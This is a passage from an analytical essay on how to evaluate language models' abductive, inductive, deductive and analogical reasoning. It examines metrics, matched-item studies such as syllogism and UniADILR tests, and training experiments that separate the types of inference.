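Held-out cases don't remove underdetermination either. The test's author generates them from the intended rule, so if that rule is doubling, the author will hold out 16, and a solver who found n² − n + 2 will still be marked wrong. The test is fair only if the visible cases make the intended rule clearly better than its rivals, which three numbers may not do. If a model can state its rule in a form a program can run, the evaluator can test that rule on many held-out cases and learn whether the model has a rule and how far it holds.

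### Abduction with a reference answer

The simplest metric for abduction is selection accuracy, the share of items on which the model picks the right explanation from a list. It is easy to score and repeatable, but it measures only hypothesis selection, and a model gets full credit even if it finds the answer by eliminating the other options.

Some items have more than one right explanation and let the model tick several. Exact set match gives a mark only if the model ticks all the right options and no others. Set F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of ticked options that are right with the share of right options that the model ticked.

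Marking explanations that a model writes itself is harder, but a solver can do it in a formal setting. For a ProofWriter item, a program can add the model's proposed missing fact to the rules and check whether the conclusion can then be proved. The program must reject the conclusion itself as the missing fact, because adding it would always make the proof succeed.

Outside formal settings, evaluators often measure how similar an explanation is to a reference that a person wrote, for instance by counting shared words. A wrong explanation can score very well this way. "The web server's password has expired" and "The mail server's password has expired" share nearly every word but refer to different machines. *Wiring the 'Why'* reports both accuracy and word overlap for AbductionRules, a dataset in which models supply missing facts. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, scored 20.0 per cent for accuracy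 but 73.6 for word overlap. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 86.8 and 95.3, so it led by about 67 points on accuracy and 22 on word overlap.

A language model acting as judge can compare meanings instead of words, so it can recognise a reworded explanation. But its own errors affect the score, and it will normally reject a good explanation that differs in meaning from the reference. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a single reference causes this problem. Nine language models proposed hypotheses for 1,500 problems, and 17,835 of these hypotheses fitted the observations. Marking against one reference would count around 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong. But "plausible" here means only that a hypothesis fits the four or fewer observations shown to the model, so further evidence would rightly eliminate many of the rejected hypotheses.

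### Abduction without a reference answer

He and colleagues propose scoring a whole set of hypotheses by three properties, none of which requires a reference:

- Consistency: the hypothesis reproduces every observation.
- Generalizability: the hypothesis makes a definite prediction for a large share of a fixed collection of other inputs.
- Diversity: the hypotheses in the set make different predictions from one another.

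In one of their examples, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all produce the output 1. A table listing those three pairs is consistent but predicts no output for any other input. "Reverse the digits" is also consistent and covers every whole number. "The output is always 1" is the most general of the three because it covers numbers of any kind.

They calculate diversity in two ways. Suppose that for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, one hypothesis predicts 1, 2, 3 and another predicts 1, 2, 2. Together, the two hypotheses predict four distinct input-output pairs and share two.

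γ = distinct predictions / number of inputs = 4/3

β = 1 − (shared predictions / distinct predictions) = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2

For more than two hypotheses, β is the average over all pairs. A model that keeps rewording one idea gets a γ close to 1 and a β close to 0.

These measures reward definite predictions, even if the predictions are false or the hypothesis isn't sensible. The hypothesis "1, 10 and 100 produce 1, and everything else produces 7" would get full marks for consistency and generalizability, and would also increase diversity. He and colleagues checked their score against hidden cases, however, and in most settings the higher-scoring of two hypotheses was more likely to fit those cases. This advantage tended to shrink as the number of hidden cases rose from one to four.

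He et al. call their problems abductive, but the problems are arguably inductive because the missing part is a general rule, as in an ARC puzzle. The measures apply whichever label is correct.

Sun and Saparov deliberately use the same metrics for inductive and abductive items. Each item describes invented categories of creature and gives some facts about individuals, but leaves certain facts out. In an inductive item, the model might be told that three dalpists are rainy and have to propose that all dalpists are. In an abductive item, it might be told that all dalpists are brown, rainy and liquid, and that Jerry is too, and have to propose that Jerry is a dalpist. Weak accuracy counts hypotheses that explain every observation, while strong accuracy counts only those that match the simplest explanation, which Sun and Saparov know because they removed the facts themselves.

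Between these two, a quality score measures parsimony, or how economically the hypotheses do their work:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per reference hypothesis

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the proofs of the observations. A set of hypotheses that fails to explain every observation scores zero. In the paper's example, the reference has three hypotheses, each with three uses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model proposes the first two but replaces the third with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 uses, for an average of 2. Dividing by the reference's average of 3 gives a quality of 2/3. A model that repeated each observation as its own explanation would average one use and score 1/3, even though its weak accuracy would be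 perfect.

Such differences are common in practice. All seven models that Sun and Saparov tested, including GPT-5.4 and o3, did well when one fact was missing from a simple set of categories. When several facts were missing from the most complex sets, every model still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low.

To see whether people agree with the quality score, the researchers asked three annotators to choose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions. The score ranked the annotators' choice first 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a rule based on length and 33 per cent for chance. However, the instructions told the annotators to prefer concise hypotheses, which accounts for some of that agreement. The simplest explanation is also not always the true one, since a patient can have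 two common illnesses instead of one rare one.

Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, combined parsimony with other criteria in a system called IBE-Eval. A language model received a question with two possible causes or effects and wrote an argument for each. IBE-Eval then scored the arguments on four features:

- Consistency: whether a logic program could derive the conclusion from the argument's steps.
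- Parsimony: how few steps the derivation took and how few new concepts the argument introduced.
- Coherence: how strongly the "if" part of each step supported the "then" part, as rated by another model.
- Uncertainty: how much hedging language, such as "might be", the argument contained.

A simple statistical model, fitted to a small set of examples, combined the four measures into one score. It picked the argument for the right option up to 77 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.64, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5 as judge, although the human judges were the researchers themselves. The models that wrote the arguments, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long out of date, and a developer could easily train a newer model to stop hedging.

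The consistency result matters most for premise 2. Choosing by consistency alone gave the right argument only 51 to 55 per cent of the time, because the models could build a logically consistent case for the wrong option about as easily as for the right one. A deductive proof is judged entirely on its validity, but validity barely helped here in choosing between explanations.

### Explanations as evidence arrives

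All of these metrics score an explanation once, after the evidence has been given. But doctors and engineers receive evidence in pieces, revise their explanations and decide what to ask next. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) also tested these abilities in *AbductionBench*. They converted 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and everyday stories, to a common format and ran eight language models on them, from GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash to the very small Qwen-3.5-2B.

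The datasets present evidence in three ways. In the 21 that the researchers call static, the model gets all the evidence at the start. In the five interactive datasets, it asks questions or runs tests, and its choices determine what evidence it gets. In the one passive dataset, evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model gives its best explanation after each new piece.

The researchers scored single-choice answers by accuracy, multiple-selection answers by exact set match and F1, formal answers by exact match, and most free-text explanations with a judge model, gpt-oss-120b. They sampled 50 items from each dataset. They ran the static items three times per model, both with and without a request for a written chain of thought, and the others once.

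The passive dataset comes from AthenaBench, a test in which models identify the group behind a cyberattack. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the attackers' motives and techniques, spread over four to six turns. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

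Only 79 of the 400 runs ended with the right group, so at least 235 kept the same wrong answer throughout. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its runs but never found the right group. The order of the evidence may have contributed to models keeping their early answers, because each case began with the group's profile and motivation, and later pieces may have added less. A final score alone wouldn't show whether a model had never reconsidered or had reconsidered badly.

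In the interactive datasets, the judge model labelled each question or test as relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer. Only 35 per cent of runs began with a relevant one. Those runs ended in a correct answer 39.7 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for the rest. The share of relevant questions and tests also fell as runs went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna.

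These patterns have more than one explanation. A model that understands a case will ask better questions and diagnose it better, so a good first question need not cause the right diagnosis. Late steps occur only in longer runs, which tend to be the harder cases. Still, an evaluator can measure a question's relevance separately from the final answer, and that relevance concerns a part of abduction that static items leave out.

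Salimi and colleagues also had the judge model assess the written chains of thought. Across three of the larger models, chains that led to correct answers used 72 per cent of the supplied observations on average, compared with 61 per cent for incorrect ones. The share of helpful steps was 72 per cent in correct chains and 19 per cent in incorrect ones, but the judge judged helpfulness against the correct answer, so this measure partly repeats the final score.

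Even within abductive selection, success depended heavily on the kind of case. Jev is a commercial system that chooses among options without writing text. On e-CARE, a dataset of short everyday causes and effects, it scored 88.0 per cent and matched or beat most of the language models. On True Detective, a dataset of long mystery stories, it scored 36.0 per cent, while the best language model scored 73.3 per cent.

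### Analogy

A solver can make two kinds of mistake on an analogical item: matching the two cases badly, or matching them well and drawing a bad conclusion. Marking only the answer can miss the first kind. Suppose an item asks which box corresponds to the square, the rectangle with the largest area for its perimeter. A model might match area to surface area and perimeter to volume, and so infer that the cube has the largest surface area of all boxes with the same volume. The cube actually has the smallest, but the model would still answer "the cube" and get full marks.

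To catch this, the evaluator can also ask for the mapping as a list of pairs. The model in this example gets two of the four pairs right, rectangle with box and square with cube, and swaps the other two. Half credit may be too generous, because an analogy depends on the relations among its parts, and the swap breaks the relation that matters. A stricter rule would give credit only if the whole mapping preserves that relation. Some analogies have more than one defensible mapping, so the answer key should include all of them. When the answer is wrong, the evaluator can also use the mapping to tell which of the two mistakes the model made.

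Recall is the other difficulty, since many standard analogies are famous and a model may have seen both the problem and its answer in training. Evaluators can change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In one common puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what ijk changes to. The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is ijl. An evaluator could instead use an invented alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z. If xlk changes to xlw, then wbf should change to wbz. A model that answers wbg has probably fallen back on the ordinary alphabet.

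A lower score on altered puzzles doesn't prove that the model relied on memory for the originals, because the new alphabet also makes the puzzle harder. To help separate these explanations, evaluators can include a control item that requires only naming the letter after f in the new alphabet. If the model gets that right but still fails the analogy, the unfamiliar order is unlikely to be the whole problem. The same reasoning applies to deductive items, where invented words serve the same purpose as the new alphabet.

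### How far the metric moves a score

Salimi and colleagues used two of their datasets, ART and e-CARE, in several formats, so readers can see how much a score depends on the format and the metric. ART gives the beginning and end of a short everyday story and asks what happened in between. The table gives average percentages across the systems tested.

| What the system does | Metric | ART | e-CARE |
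|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one explanation | Accuracy | 84.5 | 82.8 |
| Ticks one or more explanations | Exact set match | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Ticks one or more explanations | Set F1 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Writes an explanation | Judge model | 38.2 | 47.5 |

Only the two middle rows show the effect of the metric alone, because they are based on the same answers. On ART, the change from exact set match to F1 adds 7.8 points. If each item has one right explanation out of two, ticking both scores zero under exact match and two-thirds of a mark under F1, so the gap implies that both were ticked in about 12 per cent of answers. The cause of the drop from 84.5 to 75.0 is less certain, because the metric became stricter and the instructions also changed. A system that may tick both options can make a mistake that wasn't possible before. The fall to 38.2 combines the effects of a new task, a new metric and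 any errors by the judge. The researchers reviewed samples of the judge's verdicts but did not measure its reliability systematically.

Luck accounts for part of these gaps, and a standard correction can remove it. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, with chance c of being right each time. Its accuracy p will be k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

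k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Cohen's kappa has the same form, with agreement in place of accuracy. On items with two options, c is 0.5, so an accuracy of 87 per cent becomes (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.74. On items with five options, c is 0.2, so 60 per cent becomes (0.60 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.50. The correction can reverse the order of two scores, since 70 per cent on two options becomes 0.40, which is below the 0.50 for 60 per cent on five options.

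Correcting for guessing turns ART's 84.5 per cent on single choice into 0.69. Guessing is unlikely to produce a correct written explanation, so the 38.2 per cent on writing stays at about 0.38. The gap between choosing and writing shrinks from 46 points to 31, so a third of it came from guessing. When the task is to tick boxes, a random choice among the first option, the second and both would be right a third of the time, so 75.0 per cent becomes about 0.63, between the other two scores.

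The formula assumes that a system either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A system that can rule out three of five options will guess correctly about half the time, not one time in five, so the correction will overstate how many answers it can identify.

The same effects can create a difference between types where none exists. Suppose a system can solve 60 per cent of both the deductive and the abductive items. The deductive items are yes-or-no questions, so the system guesses half of the remainder correctly and scores 80 per cent. The abductive items require written explanations, and the judge rejects a quarter of the good ones because they differ from the reference, so the system scores 45 per cent. The entire 35-point gap comes from the metrics and formats. An evaluator can avoid most of this by using the same format, number of options and metric for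 both types, although one type's items might still be harder.

Premise 2 is therefore right about standards but only partly right about metrics. Validity determines whether a deduction is correct but does little to identify the best explanation, so the types of inference differ in what makes an answer good. But the suitable metric depends more on the form of the answer than on the type of inference. A solver can check ProofWriter's abductive answers, the measures of parsimony and diversity work for rules as well as explanations, and exact match can score a multiple-choice item of any type. An evaluator can choose a metric for each item based on the form of its answer, but comparing types requires matching metrics.

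## How models compare across types on matched tasks

Premise 3 is that systems perform differently across types of inference, and that neither difficulty nor format accounts for this. *Wiring the 'Why'* pooled accuracy figures from three earlier papers and reported a median of 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. These gaps seem to support the first part of the premise, that the differences exist, but most of the figures for different types come from different datasets. The few studies that match their tasks more closely show a less clear pattern.

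### Why scores from unrelated benchmarks don't compare

The survey's datasets differ in format as well as in type of inference. RuleTaker, one of the deductive datasets, consists of true-or-false questions, while one of the abductive datasets requires a written explanation linking two events in a story.

Difficulty alone can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, successive versions of Chollet's grid puzzles, demand the same type of inference and use the same format and metric. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language model Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 per cent on the first version and 68.8 per cent on the second.

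Scores within abduction vary even more. In the survey's own tests, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent on AbductionRules and 21.5 per cent on ProofWriter, although both involve finding missing facts that would make a conclusion provable. AbductionRules requires one fact, while ProofWriter requires every fact that would be enough by itself and counts an answer only if the whole list is right. With partial credit for incomplete lists, GPT-5.4's ProofWriter score rises to 61.6.

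AbductionRules and ProofWriter differ by 78 points, more than twice the gap between the pooled medians for deduction and abduction. Choosing a single dataset to represent abduction could therefore make it look like a model's best or worst type of inference.

According to the survey, few experiments have run the same models with the same methods on several types of inference, and the models it covers are mostly old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Collections of existing exam questions, such as LogiEval, don't solve the problem, because sorting questions by type afterwards doesn't equalise their content or difficulty. A fair comparison requires pairs of items built to match in content and difficulty but differ in the type of inference.

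### One pair of sentences, two questions

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compares models on deductive and abductive tasks that are nearly identical except for the type of inference. Each item gives a general rule, such as "Everything the shop sells is waterproof", and a statement about particular things, such as "These shoes are waterproof". In the deductive version, the model has to choose what follows from the two statements, and in the abductive version, it has to choose the hypothesis that best explains the second. The options are the same in both: the shop sells these shoes, it doesn't, or neither.

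For this pair, the deductive answer is "neither", because the shoes could have come from somewhere else. The abductive answer is that the shop sells them, which would explain why they are waterproof. Reversing the rule, so that the shop sells everything that is waterproof, swaps the two answers. The deductive answer is now that the shop sells these shoes, and the abductive answer is "neither", because being sold there doesn't explain why they keep water out.

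Abe and colleagues filled eight patterns of this kind with 27 sets of terms, which produced 216 items of each type. They tested four models, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with eight. The table gives the percentage of items each model got right.

| Model | Worked examples | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 31.0 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 41.7 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 37.5 | 43.5 |
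| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 29.6 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 28.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 28.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 75.5 | 84.7 |

Abduction came out lower in all eight comparisons, and in half of them it fell below the 33.3 per cent that guessing would earn.

Without worked examples, GPT-4 got 156 deductive items and 90 abductive items right. Most of that gap (48 of 66) came from items whose correct answer was "neither". GPT-4 got 48 of 108 such items right in the deductive set and none of 108 in the abductive set. When one of the other two options was correct, it got all 108 deductive items and 90 of 108 abductive items right.

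In each of the 108 abductive items that GPT-4 missed entirely, one of the wrong options follows from the two sentences, so it would be correct if the question were deductive. GPT-4 chose that option 103 times. Abe and colleagues conclude that deduction influenced the model's answers without fully replacing abduction, since GPT-4 rarely gave the deductive answer on the remaining items.

The answer key also favoured deduction. The option containing "not" was right for 81 deductive items but only 27 abductive ones, so a solver that always chose it would score 37.5 per cent on deduction and 12.5 per cent on abduction. When the premises contained "no" or "not", GPT-4 picked the negative option on 71.0 per cent of deductive items and 67.9 per cent of abductive ones. That option was right for half of these deductive items but only a sixth of the abductive ones, so a similar tendency lost GPT-4 far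 more marks on abduction.

The models also had no room to reason in writing, because the study capped answers at ten tokens, roughly a few words. Llama 3 70B's abductive score doubled with eight examples, which suggests that it had misunderstood the question without them. But GPT-4 did worse with the same examples, so a misunderstanding that examples can fix doesn't fully explain the results.

The study also tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an inference by how believable its content is. Some rules agreed with common sense (people who had a fun time are smiling), some contradicted it (everything made in the sweet restaurant is spicy) and others did neither. Models scored lower on rules that contradicted common sense than on rules that agreed with it in all eight abductive tests and six of the eight deductive tests. The other two deductive tests were ties. GPT-4 without examples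 scored 12 points lower on abduction and 6 points lower on deduction when the rules contradicted common sense. Believability therefore affects both types of inference, and separate scores for deduction and abduction would not show this effect.

### Three types from the same three parts

*Evaluating Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Sheng, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also included induction. Its dataset, UniADILR, builds every item from a rule (canids have thick fur), a fact (the fox is a canid) and a further statement (the fox has thick fur). The model receives one of the three as a target and must find the sentences that support it in a passage that also contains 10 to 20 distracting sentences.

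The target determines the type of inference. If the target is "the fox has thick fur", the item is deductive, because the rule that canids have thick fur and the fact that the fox is a canid prove it. If the target is "the fox is a canid", the item is abductive, because being a canid would explain the fur. If the target is the rule, the item is inductive, with the fox as the observed case. Most items use invented words so that models can't rely on general knowledge. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks exactly the right sentences.

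The table gives average scores over several kinds of prompt for the three strongest models that Sheng and colleagues tested without further training.

| Model | Abduction | Deduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 73.9 |

All three models scored lowest on abduction. GPT-4's 11.9 per cent is below the 16.7 per cent average for simple text-matching methods on the synthetic items, though that average covers all three types of inference together.

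Sheng and colleagues suggest that the web contains little abductive text for models to learn from. The design of the task may be another reason. Models are given the hypothesis and asked for the evidence, so the task doesn't test whether they can generate explanations or choose among them. The evidence also doesn't prove the hypothesis, since many animals with thick fur aren't canids, so a model that searches the passage for a proof won't find one. The lack of a proof can't fully explain the results, because the inductive items lack one too and GPT-4 did best on those. But when the researchers asked models to name the type of reasoning they had used, the most common answer was "deduction", especially from the GPT models. This is consistent with GPT-4's tendency to give deductive answers to abductive questions about syllogisms.

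Models can learn to answer the abductive items. Sheng and colleagues trained two small T5 models on one type of inference at a time, and each model then scored between 99.7 and 100 per cent on new synthetic items of that type. The untrained models' low scores therefore don't come from the abductive items being unanswerable.

Abduction is also the weakest type for the larger T5, which averages 52.2 per cent on the abductive test across the four training sets, compared with 68.7 for deduction and 66.1 for induction. The paper's table of averages seems to contradict its other results by listing abduction as this model's best type, at 65.1 per cent. But that figure matches the model's average over all three tests after training on abduction, so it measures how far abductive training carries over, not how well the model handles abduction.

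The order of induction and deduction is much less settled. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on induction, while Llama 2 70B did better on deduction. Induction has the lowest median of the three types in the survey's pool, which includes these results.

### Working forwards and backwards

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Logic*, compared deduction and abduction on a much larger scale. They generated 256 logical templates, some deductive and some abductive, at four levels of difficulty. A language model then turned each template into problems about everyday subjects, and a program produced versions with meaningless strings of letters. The result, ContextHub, has 18,240 problems. The paper reports 12 subject domains but lists 11, plus the abstract version.

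Most of the models that Hua and colleagues tested did better on the deductive problems in most domains. This appears to agree with the other two studies, but at least one of the problems classed as abductive can be solved by deduction. Its premises are that an area shaped by powerful erosion or uplift will have tall, steep mountains, and that a particular area has none. The question is whether powerful erosion has shaped that area.

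In one problem that the paper labels abductive, erosion would have produced mountains and there are none, so erosion cannot have shaped the area. This is deductive by the study's own definition, because nothing needs explaining and no later discovery could overturn the conclusion while the premises stand. The paper's other abductive examples also state that an outcome is false and ask about something earlier in the chain. The study therefore compares two directions of deduction, forwards from conditions to an outcome and backwards from a missing outcome to its conditions.

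People also find the backward step harder. The researchers reviewed 970 wrong answers by GPT-4o, drawn from both halves of the dataset, and attributed about a quarter of them to the model's failure to see that "if P, then Q" also means "if not Q, then not P". An evaluator could reasonably report a score for this skill, but "abduction" would be the wrong name for it.

ContextHub is more useful for studying the effect of content, because it uses the same templates in every domain. Its F1 scores, out of 100, balance performance on true, false and undetermined answers. On the easiest deductive problems, GPT-4o scored 100 with strings of letters, 89.5 with technology and 67.4 with mathematics. On the hardest, it scored 83.5 with letters and 45.6 with mathematics. By contrast, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the easiest problems when they were about people (90.0) than when they used letters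 (78.3).

Rewording a deductive problem without changing its logical form could lower GPT-4o's score by 33 points. In the syllogism study, changing the question from deduction to abduction lowered GPT-4's score by about 31 points. If a benchmark's deductive items use symbols and its abductive items use stories, the wording alone could produce a gap of that size.

### Detective cases

The main evidence against differences between types comes from *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026), which adapted a detective board game of the same name. The game's cases aren't available online. The solver reads an introduction, then visits locations one by one to collect clues, answering the case's questions after each visit. Five computer science undergraduates and more than 20 language models worked through 11 cases with a total of 37 questions.

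GPT-4.1 graded the written answers from 0 to 3 using a rubric for each question. On a set of sample answers, its grades matched a human marker's 87.4 per cent of the time, close to the 88.6 per cent agreement between two human markers. The overall score averages the grades for a solver's final answers with those for answers given throughout the case, so solving a case early raises the score. People averaged 1.43, and the best player scored 1.80. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 and GPT-5 scored 2.10.

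To compare types, Leelawat and Griffin had another version of GPT-5 rate how much each question depended on induction, deduction and abduction, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The ratings averaged 1.1 for induction, 2.4 for deduction and 3.1 for abduction. They then tested whether the ratings predicted the difference between a model's score and the average person's score on each question. Using this difference accounts for difficulty, because a question everyone gets wrong doesn't count against the model.

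None of the ratings for type of inference predicted the difference between the models and people. For GPT-5, the estimated effects were +0.06 for induction, −0.02 for deduction and +0.01 for abduction. The largest effect for GPT-4.1 was −0.22 for deduction, with an interval from −0.50 to +0.06, which includes zero. The length of the case mattered more than any type of inference. Both models did worse relative to people on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words.

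The one exception came right after the introduction, before any clues from the locations, when GPT-5's lead over people was greater on questions that depended more on induction (+0.28, 90 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.52). But Leelawat and Griffin tested all three types at this stage, and three independent tests at that level would produce at least one false alarm 27 per cent of the time even if none of the types mattered. They also describe GPT-5's successful answers as bold leaps from several slight clues, which sounds more like abduction.

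The lack of an overall effect is informative, but it contradicts the matched studies less directly than it may seem to. The study measures the difference between model and human scores, so it can't detect whether abduction is harder than deduction for both models and people. It might also miss a modest weakness that only models have, since the interval for GPT-5 on abduction runs from −0.25 to +0.32 on a scale with a maximum score of 3.

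The ratings are another weak point. They came from a single model, with no second rater to check them, and random rating errors tend to shrink any effect towards zero. Leelawat and Griffin say the questions were very difficult to rate because most of them mix all three types. Few questions depended heavily on induction, which leaves little contrast to measure.

Even so, these results make it hard to believe that recent models have a severe problem specific to abduction. The questions depended mainly on abduction, the answers were in free text, and GPT-5 beat the best of the five human players. The syllogism study and UniADILR tested no model as capable as GPT-5.

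### Strong induction and weak deduction in 2024

Two years earlier, models had seemed weaker at deduction than at induction. *Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in two forms. In the deductive form, the model was given the rule and had to apply it, for example by adding two numbers in base 8. In the inductive form, it saw eight solved examples and had to work out the rule. Other tasks used sentences with unusual word order, maps with altered directions, and ciphers.

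The inductive form used a method called SolverLearner, in which the model wrote its rule as a Python function and an interpreter applied the function to new cases. GPT-4 got every inductive task completely right. In the deductive form, both models did well at arithmetic in base 10 but fell short on many unfamiliar task versions, such as arithmetic in an unusual base.

The comparison gave induction a large advantage, because Python applied the rule in the inductive tasks, while the model had to apply it unaided in the deductive ones. Cheng and colleagues designed it this way to separate finding a rule from using it, and they say they wanted to locate the harder step, not to compare the two abilities directly. When the models had to find the rule from the same kind of examples and also apply it themselves, they struggled. The researchers also left out chain of thought, which they regarded as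 an aid to deduction.

The inductive tasks were also unusually well constrained. One prompt gives 76 + 76 = 174 in an unknown base. Six plus six is twelve, and the sum ends in 4, so dividing twelve by the base must leave a remainder of 4. Only base 8 does that and allows the digit 7. Once the solver knows that the rule is a number base, a single example determines the answer, so this apparently inductive task is close to deduction. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a unique solution, which avoids the underdetermination of series such as 2, 4, 8.

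### Proofs and games in late 2026

GPT-4's poor arithmetic in base 9 is no longer a good reason to call the best models weak at deduction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Its main result also has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

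These proofs show that AI systems can produce very long chains of valid deduction, but they don't provide a separate score for deduction. Finding a proof also requires guessing which intermediate results to try, and a checker can reject faulty steps along the way, so the finished proof doesn't show how often the model's unaided deductions fail.

Models have also improved quickly at working out unfamiliar rules, but they still score poorly on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games whose goals and rules the player has to discover by playing. Vahdati and colleagues report that in a July 2025 preview, the best AI system scored 12.58 per cent for how efficiently it used its actions, while most human attempts succeeded. When the full version came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1 per cent.

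Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent on the standard setup by November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The change of setup alone raised Astra's score by about 30 points, as much as the largest zero-example gap between deduction and abduction in the syllogism study.

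A proof of one famous conjecture and a percentage score on a set of games can't show whether the same model is better at deduction or induction, and neither result isolates abduction. The three studies with paired or shared-template items allow such comparisons, but they tested only models released by 2024. Repeating the syllogism test on a current model would take only 432 short questions. If the answer key were balanced and the model could write out its reasoning, the test would show whether the gap between deduction and abduction found in earlier models persists in that model.

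## Whether training and longer reasoning affect the types differently

A model may score higher on deduction than on abduction just because the abductive items were harder. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by keeping the same items and seeing which scores change when they train the model further or let it write out more reasoning.

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a change affects performance on one task but not another, or raises performance on one and lowers it on the other. If a single reasoning ability determined a model's scores on both deduction and abduction, and more of that ability never lowered either score, then training that raised deduction from 60 to 70 per cent must have increased the ability, so abduction couldn't fall. If abduction does fall, a single ability isn't enough to explain the scores.

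Often only one score changes. Deduction might rise from 60 to 80 while abduction stays at 5, perhaps because both depend on a single ability and the abductive items are still too hard for the improvement to show. A double dissociation, in which a second change favours the other type, rules out this explanation. Suppose different training, starting from the same model, raises abduction to 40 and leaves deduction at 60. If both scores depended on one ability, the second training would have improved it more than the first, since only the second raised abduction. Deduction should then have risen to at least 80 instead of staying at 60.

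Even so, the two abilities may not be types of inference. Training one copy of a model on chess and another on French verbs would also produce a double dissociation. A model trained on a deductive dataset learns that dataset's vocabulary, answer format and shortcuts along with any deduction, so a gain is weak evidence of better deduction unless it carries over to other deductive tasks.

### Training one type at a time

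Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, trained three copies of a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. Each copy had a different task: the deductive copy had to find truth values that satisfy a set of logical formulas, the inductive copy had to complete number sequences, and the abductive copy had to work backwards through a network of rules, from a goal to the facts that would establish it. The researchers then merged the copies by multiplying their parameters by 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction, and adding the results.

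The original 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.3 per cent on seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding and science. The three specialists averaged between 36.5 and 37.0, and the merged model 37.8. At 32 billion parameters, the merged model and the deductive specialist both averaged 48.1, so merging brought no gain over that specialist.

Hu and colleagues also counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of the three specialists solved it, which raised the smaller model's average from 38.8 to 49.9. They concluded that the specialists' strengths were complementary. But three attempts usually solve more problems than one, and the study didn't test three copies trained on deduction with different random seeds, which would also differ in which problems they solved. It also didn't sort the benchmark problems by inference type, so it can't show that the abductive specialist was better at abduction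 outside its training tasks.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested each specialist on all three types. They reused Hu and colleagues' tasks but fixed the abductive one, which models could originally answer by checking whether the goal appeared in the rules. Their models learned by imitating solutions from a larger "teacher" model. The table shows the percentage of 100 test questions of each type that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, with Qwen3-30B as its teacher.

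| Training | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 32.0 | 1.7 |
| Deduction | 67.3 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| Induction | 25.7 | 78.0 | 2.3 |
| Abduction | 34.7 | 28.0 | 39.7 |

Training on one type of inference improved scores on that type far more than training on the other types did. A single general ability can't explain this pattern, because the training that improved induction most would then also have improved deduction most.

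But each type had only one task, so we can't tell from the table whether models learned induction or only number sequences. The tasks also fit their labels loosely. The deductive task is to find truth values that make some formulas true, and the abductive task is to find truth values that make a goal true. Both require answers in the same structured format. This overlap may be why abductive training raised deduction scores by 21 points.

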